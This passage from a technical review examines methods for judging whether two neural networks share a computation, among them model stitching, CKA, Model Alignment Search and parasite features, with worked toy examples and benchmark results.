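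They conclude that direct matching is the better measure of similarity, and that task-loss stitching remains useful as evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar. But the shear pair fails from B to A even with the best linear map, so a failed stitch shows only that no linear map makes the sender's information usable by the receiver, not that the networks compute different things. Direct matching barely beats guessing when used between transformers, and the two XOR networks pass it, though a good detector would at least flag the activation (½, ½) as abnormal.

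Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested senders that could not plausibly share the receiver's computation. They stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched networks trained for different tasks, on different kinds of data, into networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (ImageNet). These stitches succeeded, as did stitches from random noise, as long as the noise formed clusters. If each class has its own cluster, a linear map can relabel the clusters regardless of where they came from.

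*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) reports that Smith and colleagues also found that stitched activations can have a lower intrinsic dimension than the receiver's own, meaning that they vary in fewer independent ways. We would expect this if the maps produce a few activations that work and leave out the rest of the receiver's normal variety, as the map to $(0, v)$ does.

In task-loss stitching, pairs of networks that don't share a computation can pass at a very high rate, at least when the sender's activations separate the classes. For such senders, a pass is about as likely without a shared computation as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it mainly shows that the sender's activations encode the label.

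### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Networks can give the same labels while relying on different cues, and ordinary stitching does not detect this. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes fitting the map on unusual inputs that expose the difference.

For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation as the picture at the sender's chosen layer. They then fit the map on the adjusted noise, using the receiver's response to that noise as the target, and test the combined network on ordinary pictures. If the receiver also responds similarly to each picture and its matching noise, the map should work as well as before. If it doesn't, the map has been fitted to responses that are wrong for the pictures.

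In the main test, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. One sender was trained on the same pictures with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. This sender did barely better than chance on pictures without the pixel, so it had learned almost nothing about cats or ships. With ordinary stitching, it still looked highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers, whether the map was trained by direct matching, on the receiver's outputs or on the true labels. With the adjusted noise, similarity fell to chance when the target came from the receiver. Maps trained on the true labels still made the two networks look similar, because each noise image kept the label of its original picture and the target did not depend on the receiver.

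The more similar a sender was to the receiver, the less it lost. From most to least similar, the senders were the receiver itself, a copy with another random start, a network trained mostly without labels, and the pixel network. In another test, the pixels appeared only when the map was fitted, so neither network had seen them before. Ordinary stitching still used them, which means the map itself had learned a shortcut. The new method greatly reduced this reliance on the pixels.

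These results make sense, but Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check them against, and they tested only image classifiers. The method also tests only whether the receiver responds to distinctions that the sender ignores. The AND and XOR networks distinguish all four of their inputs, so they would still pass. The subtracting XOR network doesn't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), but the adding network outputs 1 for both, so a map trained on the adding network's outputs would pass as well.

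### Swapping part of an activation between networks

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation, so a map can discard any information that would hurt the receiver's performance. Grant's method, Model Alignment Search, replaces only part of the activation and keeps the rest. It combines stitching with the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction.

Each network gets its own invertible matrix, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, which recodes its activations so that the first few coordinates hold the information the networks are supposed to share. A swap from A to B runs A on a source input and B on a base input, recodes both activations, and puts A's shared coordinates in place of B's:

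$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each shared coordinate and a 0 for the others. The researcher undoes B's recoding and runs B's readout on $h_{\text{new}}$. Training adjusts both matrices until the output is what it should be if only the shared information had changed.

Grant developed this method on counting tasks. In one, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens. In other versions, the network must give the remainder after dividing the count by 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Suppose A has read five objects and B three. If the shared coordinates hold the count, then replacing B's values in those coordinates with A's should make B produce five responses. The same matrices must also work for swaps from B to A and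 between two inputs to the same network.

This has several advantages over stitching. A one-way success isn't enough. The researcher can ask about one variable, such as the count, instead of the whole layer. And each additional network needs only one more matrix, so comparing ten networks takes 10 matrices where stitching every ordered pair would take 90. Grant reports that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they were trained for, and that the method can reveal differences between language models fine-tuned to be toxic and non-toxic. (A version with an extra training objective is meant for brains, where researchers can record activity but can't easily insert it.)

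For the shear pair, sending everything to $(0, v)$ is no longer enough, because the reverse swaps must work as well. Those swaps depend on recovering $v$ from B's activation, and at $k = 3$ no linear map does this well enough to give A's answer on more than about 70% of inputs. With a linear map, Model Alignment Search would therefore reject two networks that always give the same answer and carry the same information. Its general definition allows any invertible recoding, but Grant's experiments use only rotations and reflections multiplied by a scalar. A nonlinear recoding would let the shear pair pass, though allowing one would bring back the problem with unrestricted maps.

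Whether the method separates the AND and XOR networks depends on what we transfer. The XOR readout depends only on $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$, and the AND readout only on $h_3$. We rotate each network's activations so that this quantity becomes the first coordinate, up to scale, and use the scalar to correct for the difference in length, a factor of $\sqrt{6}$. Swapping that coordinate from the AND network into the XOR network makes the XOR network output the AND of the source input. The reverse swap makes the AND network output the XOR. Every swap therefore transfers the source network's output, even though the two networks compute different functions.

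In this case, the two networks share only the fact that each stores its answer along one direction. Swapping the input $x_1$ alone would fail even within the XOR network, because no sum of a source part and a base part behaves like XOR. So a successful swap supports a claim about the variable the researcher chose, and nearly any two networks have "the answer" as a variable.

### Linear maps that invent a variable

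Swaps are supposed to show that a network uses a variable, as opposed to merely containing information about it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that they can fail at this even when the alignment map is linear. (Sutter and three of the other researchers also worked on the theorem about unrestricted maps.)

They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet a linear alignment map can make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

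To see how, write $g$ for the gender neuron and $n$ for the direction that controls the verb, which is plural when $n$ is positive. For "the man" the pair $(g, n)$ is (−1, −1), and for "the woman" it is (1, −1), since both are singular. Now let the alignment map recode $(g, n)$ as

$$(g,\ n - g)$$

This recoding is linear and loses no information. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). If we swap the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man", we get (1, 0). Undoing the recoding gives $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap leaves the verb singular. The map has moved gender from a neuron with no effect on the output into a direction that affects it. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

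In general, swapping one linear coordinate changes the base activation by

$$h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{base}} = \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction the map reads from and $w$ is the direction it writes to. An invertible matrix needs only $r \cdot w = 1$, so $w$ can include as much of the verb direction as we like. A rotation must read and write along the same direction, which limits the damage. The best a rotation can do in the example is to move $n$ from −1 to 0, exactly on the border between singular and plural. If the genders were further apart, a rotation would succeed as well.

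Sutter and colleagues prove both results in general form. For invertible matrices, the result holds whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together relative to the steering margin. The two directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated things. For rotations, the groups must also be far apart. The proofs assume that the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. This is true of a model that adds correctly, but not of the gender example, where the model uses a singular verb for women too.

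### Gender and carried digits in real models

A real language model already has directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, so no one needs to add a neuron to it. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs, and tested them on 50 other pairs. Each map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the coordinates, which is slightly more general than the usual rotation.

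The false rule worked in Pythia-1B, and it worked better with the less restricted map than with a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, swaps using the less restricted map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did equally well, at about 12, so restricting the map to rotations is not a reliable safeguard. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations relied on parasites there too.

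It is plausible that a model carries a digit when it adds, unlike the idea that gender decides the number of a verb. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with a rotation. If a swap controlled the carry, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

This worked very well at layer 20 with the slightly more flexible map. On an optimistic reading, the model stores the carry in a form that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues checked this reading in three ways.

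They first trained maps so that the same difference in carry would change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. No sensible addition algorithm does this, but the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. They then removed the two dimensions that the map used, which lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after removing two random dimensions averaged 99.12%. Finally, they moved activations to many points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. With genuine number agreement in Pythia, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

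The test with arbitrary amounts seems the most convincing, because it shows that the same method would have "confirmed" nine wrong algorithms. The removal test is weaker, because the drop, though tiny, is larger than the typical variation between random removals (0.13 points), and because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues note. Neither test rules out that the model computes a carry. It could store one nonlinearly, in which case the parasite would be producing a high score even though there is no linear variable.

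Two networks could therefore both achieve high interchange intervention accuracy with the same algorithm, through linear maps, even if neither uses the variable in question. Swaps between the networks could have the same problem, because Model Alignment Search also searches for maps that produce a desired output.

### Is it wrong for a swap to use inactive directions?

A dispute about a similar problem began in 2024, when Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion. It combines a disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which would affect the output but never varies on normal inputs. Swapping along a direction halfway between the two carries information from the disconnected direction into the dormant one, which changes the output. They argued that such a halfway direction doesn't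 reflect what the model does, because the swap relies on the model's null space (the directions that its readout ignores).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that using the null space isn't a fault in itself. A network may store a variable along a direction that lies partly in the null space of later layers, and a faithful swap would then have to change the activations along that direction.

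Two small networks illustrate the disagreement. In both, the readout depends only on the second unit, and we swap along the direction (1, 1).

- The first network has the activation $(v, v)$. Half of the swap is wasted on a unit that the readout ignores, but the network does store $v$ along (1, 1), and the swap correctly replaces the base's $v$ with the source's.
- The second network has the activation $(v, 0)$. Its output is always 0, whatever $v$ is. The same swap changes the second unit to half the difference between the source's $v$ and the base's, so $v$ appears to control the output.

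Wu and colleagues' reply applies to the network with $(v, v)$, and Makelov and colleagues' objection applies to the one with $(v, 0)$. Both swaps use the null space, so its use can't distinguish the legitimate swap from the misleading one.

Sutter and colleagues attribute the fault to a map that joins two directions the model handles independently, and they treat Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case. A parasite feature can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction. For example, the gender direction isn't disconnected, because gender affects which pronoun a model chooses, and the number direction isn't dormant, because it is active whenever a subject is plural. A swap may even produce an activation that the model reaches naturally on other inputs.

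That gives a better diagnosis, but it depends on knowing when two directions are independent, and Sutter and colleagues don't fully define this. They suggest that two directions should usually count as independent if they concern unrelated features of the data, or if moving along one doesn't shift the point at which the other changes the output. Anyone who knows English can tell that gender and verb number are unrelated. A carried digit is harder to judge because a carry should affect the answer, so the case against the swap has to rest on evidence other than the swap's success.

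## Which checks would tell the cases apart?

Chance, shared inputs, a large irrelevant signal and an ignored readout can all make a linear fit misleadingly good, and a nonlinear recoding can make it misleadingly poor. Each error needs a different check, and most need only activations and outputs that are easy to record.

### Held-out and shifted inputs

Scoring a map on inputs left out of the fit reveals overfitting. For example, a layer with more units than there are inputs can fit random numbers with a perfect R², but the score collapses on new inputs. If the score holds, the relation extends to other inputs of the same kind, though it could still arise only because both layers retain information from the input.

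Testing on a different kind of input is more demanding. In the earlier example, two bits, $(b_1, b_2)$, were recoded as $(b_1, b_1b_2)$. If $b_1$ is +1 on every input used for the fit, a linear map between the two versions fits perfectly. On new inputs where $b_1$ is −1 half the time, the same map predicts $b_2$ with an R² of −1, because the linear relation held only on the original inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear alignment maps failed similarly on test texts with unseen names. A map can also fail because one of the networks gives wrong outputs on the new inputs, so it helps to compare the networks' outputs too.

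Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, using two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had embedding sizes from 16 to 256, with three different random initializations for each size. Friedman and colleagues compared the second attention layer's query and key vectors between networks of the same size. These vectors encode nesting depth, which a network needs to find the matching bracket.

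CKA between the networks rose with their width, but wider networks agreed less often about which bracket came next on strings with new bracket patterns or deeper nesting. All the networks were almost perfect on the new patterns, and their accuracy differed mainly on the deeper strings. Of the components compared, the output of the second layer's feed-forward part followed the changes in agreement most closely. So a researcher could have chosen the component that seemed most important to the algorithm and still drawn the wrong conclusion about behaviour.

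The same problem affects simplified versions of a single network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes small transformers whose simplified copies matched them well on familiar data but less well under several systematic shifts in the data.

### What would score as well without a shared computation?

The simplest baseline shuffles the inputs, as Zhou and colleagues did with their translated sentences. Any similarity that survives comes from the method or from general properties of the two layers. For two layers of $d$ units filled with independent random numbers, linear CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly

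$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.34 for 512 units and 0.80 for 4,096. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives a more general version for networks that do have something in common. With a fixed number of inputs, greater width pushes the estimated CKA towards 1, whatever the true similarity. Subtracting a shuffled baseline or using an unbiased estimate of CKA removes this inflation. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the unbiased estimate was at most 0.00054 on shuffled pairs, with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units.

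Subtracting a shuffled baseline can mislead when researchers compare every layer of A with every layer of B and keep the best score. They must also keep the best shuffled score, which may come from different layers. Suppose the best real score is 0.5 for two small models and 0.6 for two large ones, and the best shuffled scores are 0.2 and 0.4. Subtraction leaves 0.3 for the small models and 0.2 for the large ones, which reverses their order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such reversals can happen and argues that they could explain why an upward trend in CKA disappeared after calibration in earlier work. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layers in advance.

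Shuffling doesn't detect input carry-over, because carry-over depends on the real pairing. A researcher can test for it by fitting the same kind of map from the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, to B's activations. In the earlier example of three linear networks, Full 1 predicted Lean 2 perfectly although their outputs were unrelated. The raw input also predicts Lean 2 perfectly, so the fit from Full 1 is no evidence of anything Full 1 learned.

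An untrained copy of A is a stricter baseline, since it includes the nonlinear mixtures that A's architecture produces without training. This baseline is essential for flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues fitted successfully even to networks with random weights. If the trained network scores no better than its untrained copy, the score is not evidence either way about whether the two trained networks share a computation. If it scores much better, training has made B's activations easier to predict, though not necessarily in a way that either readout uses.

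### Splitting up the score

Scoring each feature that affects the output separately can reveal a signal that the map misses even when total R² is high. In the variance pair, with activations $(10s, a)$ and $(10s, b)$, the map has an R² of 1 for $s$ and 0 for $b$.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show how large a loss the usual similarity scores can miss. They deleted principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much variance they hold) from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted how many they had to delete before the damaged layer differed more from the original, by those scores, than two BERTs with different random starts differ from each other. They measured how much useful information was left with a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews, which was 80% accurate on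 the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. CKA detected the change only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

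Scoring features separately has two weaknesses. Researchers can only score features they have thought of, and a feature may be available in a network that doesn't use it. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024) investigated the second weakness by disabling parts of networks. All the similarity measures it covered responded more to changes in what a linear decoder could read than to changes in the network's performance. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many of these measures can be rewritten as comparisons of optimal linear readouts, which makes this result unsurprising.

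Fitting the map in both directions reveals when one layer contains something that the other lacks or stores nonlinearly. For instance, the map from Full 1 to Lean 1 fits perfectly, but the reverse map fits badly. High scores in both directions show that nearly the same variance is linearly available in both layers, but a small signal can still be missing from one of them, as in the variance pair, which scores 0.99 in each direction.

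When a linear map fits poorly, plotting R² against map complexity distinguishes information that is absent from information that is present in another form. R² rises to 1 with a quadratic map for the shear pair's output variable, but stays flat for the subtracting and adding XOR networks. A rise is still ambiguous, because a flexible map may be doing the computation itself. Plotting the same curve for an untrained network shows how much of the rise to discount.

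### Comparing outputs

Researchers should compare the networks' outputs input by input, since two classifiers can both be 90% accurate and make different mistakes. Athanasiadis and colleagues compare the full set of class probabilities for each input, which also picks up differences in which labels the networks rank second or third.

If the outputs differ, the networks compute different functions, whatever the R² is, though they may still share every step up to the layer under study, as the AND and XOR networks do. If the outputs agree, different behaviour on those inputs can't explain a poor linear fit, but the networks may still use different intermediate variables. Agreement on a narrow set of inputs is weak evidence, as Friedman and colleagues found with more deeply nested brackets.

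### Why matching successive layers adds nothing

It might seem that a researcher could test for shared steps without interventions, by fitting maps at two successive layers and checking whether they are consistent. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of networks A and B at one layer, and let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the functions that produce their next layers. Suppose $M$ maps $a$ exactly to $b$, and $M'$ maps A's next activation exactly to B's. Then for every fitted input $x$,

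$$M'F_A(a(x)) = F_B(b(x)) = F_B(Ma(x))$$

The first step holds because $M'$ is exact, and the second because $M$ is exact. So applying A's layer and then converting gives the same result as converting first and then applying B's layer. This follows from the two fits alone, so checking it adds no evidence. The same is true on held-out inputs where both maps are exact.

With inexact maps, the disagreement can't be large either. If $M$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, $M'$ is off by at most $\varepsilon'$, and $F_B$ magnifies differences by at most a factor of $L$, then

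$$\lVert M'F_A(a) - F_B(Ma) \rVert \le \varepsilon' + L\varepsilon$$

Lu and colleagues took alignment at successive layers as a sign that the networks' nonlinear transformations were similar. Accurate fits would ensure such agreement on the inputs they used, even if the layers behaved differently on other inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also propose a stitching method that trains the map to reproduce the receiver's activations at each later layer, up to the last one before the output. If the map reproduced the receiver's activations exactly at the layer where it is inserted, all the later activations would match too. The extra targets therefore matter only because real fits are inexact, and they penalise the errors that later layers magnify.

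To learn more about the layer functions, we need to test activations that the inputs used to fit the map don't produce. Suppose two networks both represent $(x_1, x_2)$ in one layer, where each input is 0 or 1, and compute their AND in the next. One uses $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the other uses $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The identity map between the networks is exact at both layers on all four inputs. A common intervention replaces the first layer's activation with its average over those inputs, (½, ½). The first network then computes 0 and the second computes ½.

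Some interventions produce no new activations. For example, swapping $x_1$ between two inputs gives another pair of 0s and 1s, and the networks already agree on all such pairs. Other interventions produce activations that never arise in practice, and a disagreement on those is weak evidence about how the networks will behave. The most useful interventions change one variable and otherwise keep the activation close to normal.

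The data must also determine where the map sends the new activation. Earlier, we gave the AND/XOR layer a fourth unit that holds the XOR, so the activation is $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ with $h_4 = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ on every input. One network outputs $h_4$ and the other outputs $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$. On the input (1, 0), forcing $h_4$ to 0 changes the first network's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. But the identity is not the only map that fits these four inputs exactly. The invertible linear map

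$$(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) \mapsto (h_4 - h_2 + 2h_3,\ h_2,\ h_3,\ h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3)$$

also fits them exactly, and it sends the altered activation to (0, 0, 0, 1), on which the second network outputs 0 as well. The intervention therefore shows a difference under one perfect map and none under another. A researcher has to fix the map before intervening, or add inputs that break the dependence between the units.

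Even a successful intervention is not conclusive. Sutter and colleagues call matching behaviour under intervention necessary but not sufficient, because of parasite features.

### The checks applied to the built pairs

The next table shows the results of the checks for the AND/XOR pair, the variance pair and the shear pair with $k = 3$. The two networks' outputs differ in the first two pairs and always match in the shear pair. The raw inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the first pair, $s$, $a$ and $b$ for the second, and $u$ and $v$ for the third.

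| Check | AND/XOR pair | Variance pair | Shear pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear R² on held-out inputs | Misleading: 1 | Misleading: 0.99 | Misleading: 0.53 and 0.10 |
| Refitting on a narrower set of inputs | Misses: still 1 | Catches: 0 if $s$ is constant | Catches: 1 if the size of $u$ is constant |
| Raw-input baseline | Casts doubt: 0.91 | Casts doubt: 1 | No help |
| Scoring the output feature alone | Misses: 1 | Catches: 0 | Misleading: 0.05 |
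| Fitting in both directions | Misses: 1 and 1 | Misses: 0.99 and 0.99 | Shows only an asymmetry |
| Fit against complexity | Misses: flat at 1 | Misses: flat at 0.99 | Catches: 1 with a quadratic map |
| Comparing outputs | Catches: 25% agree | Catches: 50% agree | Catches: 100% agree |
| Making the same edit in both networks | Catches | Catches | Partly catches |

For the last row, we change one signal in the first network, convert the change with the best linear map, and add the result to the second network's activation. Adding 1 to the third unit of the AND/XOR layer raises the AND network's output by 1 and lowers the XOR network's by 2. In the variance pair, flipping $a$ flips the first network's output, but the converted change is zero, so the second network's output stays the same.

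The shear pair does better under editing than under stitching. The linear map converts an increase in $v$ into an equal increase in $w$, and because B keeps its own value of $ku^2$, B's output changes exactly as A's does. Editing $u$ changes B's output but not A's. These results support a shared variable $v$ and show that B's readout depends on $u$ in a way that A's does not.

No check based on activations alone can catch the AND/XOR pair, since its activations are the same as those of two AND networks. Refitting on narrower inputs catches the other two pairs, but only if the researcher knows what to hold constant. Comparing outputs catches all three but would miss two networks that reach the same answers by different steps.

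### Planting the answer

In a real comparison, nobody knows whether the networks share a computation, so a surprising score could be a discovery or an error. Researchers can check a test by running it on pairs of networks they have built so that they know the answer.

A researcher can plant a hidden match by inserting an invertible nonlinear transform into a copy of a network and undoing it before the readout. A simple way is to split one layer's units into two groups, $p$ and $q$, replace $q$ with $q + m(p)$, where $m$ is any nonlinear function, and subtract $m(p)$ afterwards. Changing only the readout of another copy, for instance by retraining the readout on a different task, plants a mismatch.

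A linear-map test gets both planted matches and planted mismatches wrong if the planted transform is strong enough. Suppose 20 of 100 planted matches pass the test, as do all 100 planted mismatches. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so among pairs like these a good fit would be evidence against a shared computation. This ratio applies only to this mix of planted pairs. To estimate one for real networks, we would also need to know how often training produces nonlinear recodings and unused information.

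The planted signal should be about as large as the natural signals of interest. If we add a large shared signal to the shear pair, so that the activations are $(10s, u, v)$ and $(10s, u, v + 3u^2)$, the linear R² from the second network to the first rises from 0.53 to 0.99. The test now seems to pass, but a stitch fitted by direct matching still agrees with the first network on only 57% of inputs. Planting the change in a copy trained from another random start is also better, because the test then includes ordinary variation between training runs.

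Linear recodings are a useful first case because they show which differences a measure ignores. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) multiplied a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. On images of digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarities between activations changed substantially. The recoding would not affect regression or CCA. Compression methods already produce recoded copies of large language models. For example, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes QuaRot, which rotates the residual stream and absorbs the rotation into neighbouring weights. The paper also examines whether shuffled baselines behave consistently under such recodings, since an unstable baseline could make two identical functions appear different.

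Intervention tests need planted cases too. In one such case, Sutter and colleagues' language model has an inert gender neuron, so a method that concludes the neuron controls the verb must be wrong. Training can also plant differences in how units respond. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary digit classifiers with classifiers whose units responded more selectively to single digits. RSA scored 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the selective ones, an insignificant difference. This is a failure for someone interested in individual units, but RSA ignores rotations, so it is not designed to detect differences in their selectivity.

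### Benchmarks of similarity measures

Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark to test whether a similarity measure is sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can do, but not to changes that don't. From each set of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each measure, they then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

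| What varied, and how accuracy was measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's layer and random start; sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning start; sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
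| Image network's random start; corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not measured |

The misleading sentences were unlike the training data, but Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences. So activations on familiar inputs can help predict different behaviour on unfamiliar ones. In the last three rows, however, the measures did little or no better than chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in those cases, which would make the differences harder to detect.

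PWCCA had a problem with specificity. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, though rarely the best.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four test whether a measure can separate models trained with different labels, shortcuts or image and text alterations, and whether it rates nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. No measure did well throughout; CKA, for example, ranked first for text but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

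These results are for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on photographs. The first and last rows give rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores separate the groups of models, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | Regression, text | Regression, images | CKA, text | CKA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in predicted probabilities | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| True or random training labels | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
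| Reliance on different shortcuts | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Amount of altered training data | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two models solve a task in the same way. Regression separated the image models almost perfectly but did badly with the text models. For text, pairs with higher regression similarity also tended to differ more in accuracy; the correlation was −0.38, when it should have been positive. So a threshold for a "good fit" chosen on image networks may not work for language models.

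Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that models with identical behaviour may differ internally, and that a difference in predictions may come from the classifier on top of the representation. They also used only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test. A more recent paper, *From Layers to Networks* (2026), applies ReSi to a new family of measures that compare whole networks, and also describes performance as very dependent on the task.

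Wu and colleagues also combined the measures in their 2026 comparison of vision models. Their method turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models and repeatedly strengthens the links that several measures support. The combined score separated model families by 12.42 units of spread, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure. Simple averaging didn't produce the same improvement. On brain scans, the combined score also separated visual regions far better than any single measure.

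Part of this gain may come from the method itself, because strengthening links between models with similar neighbours tends to sharpen any clusters. The combined score also grouped self-supervised networks (those trained without labels) together, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. This may reflect a shared way of processing images, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but their benchmark can't confirm it because it compares the scores with each model's architecture and training method. Testing the score on networks with known algorithms, such as Sun and Toneva's permutation transformers, would be more direct.
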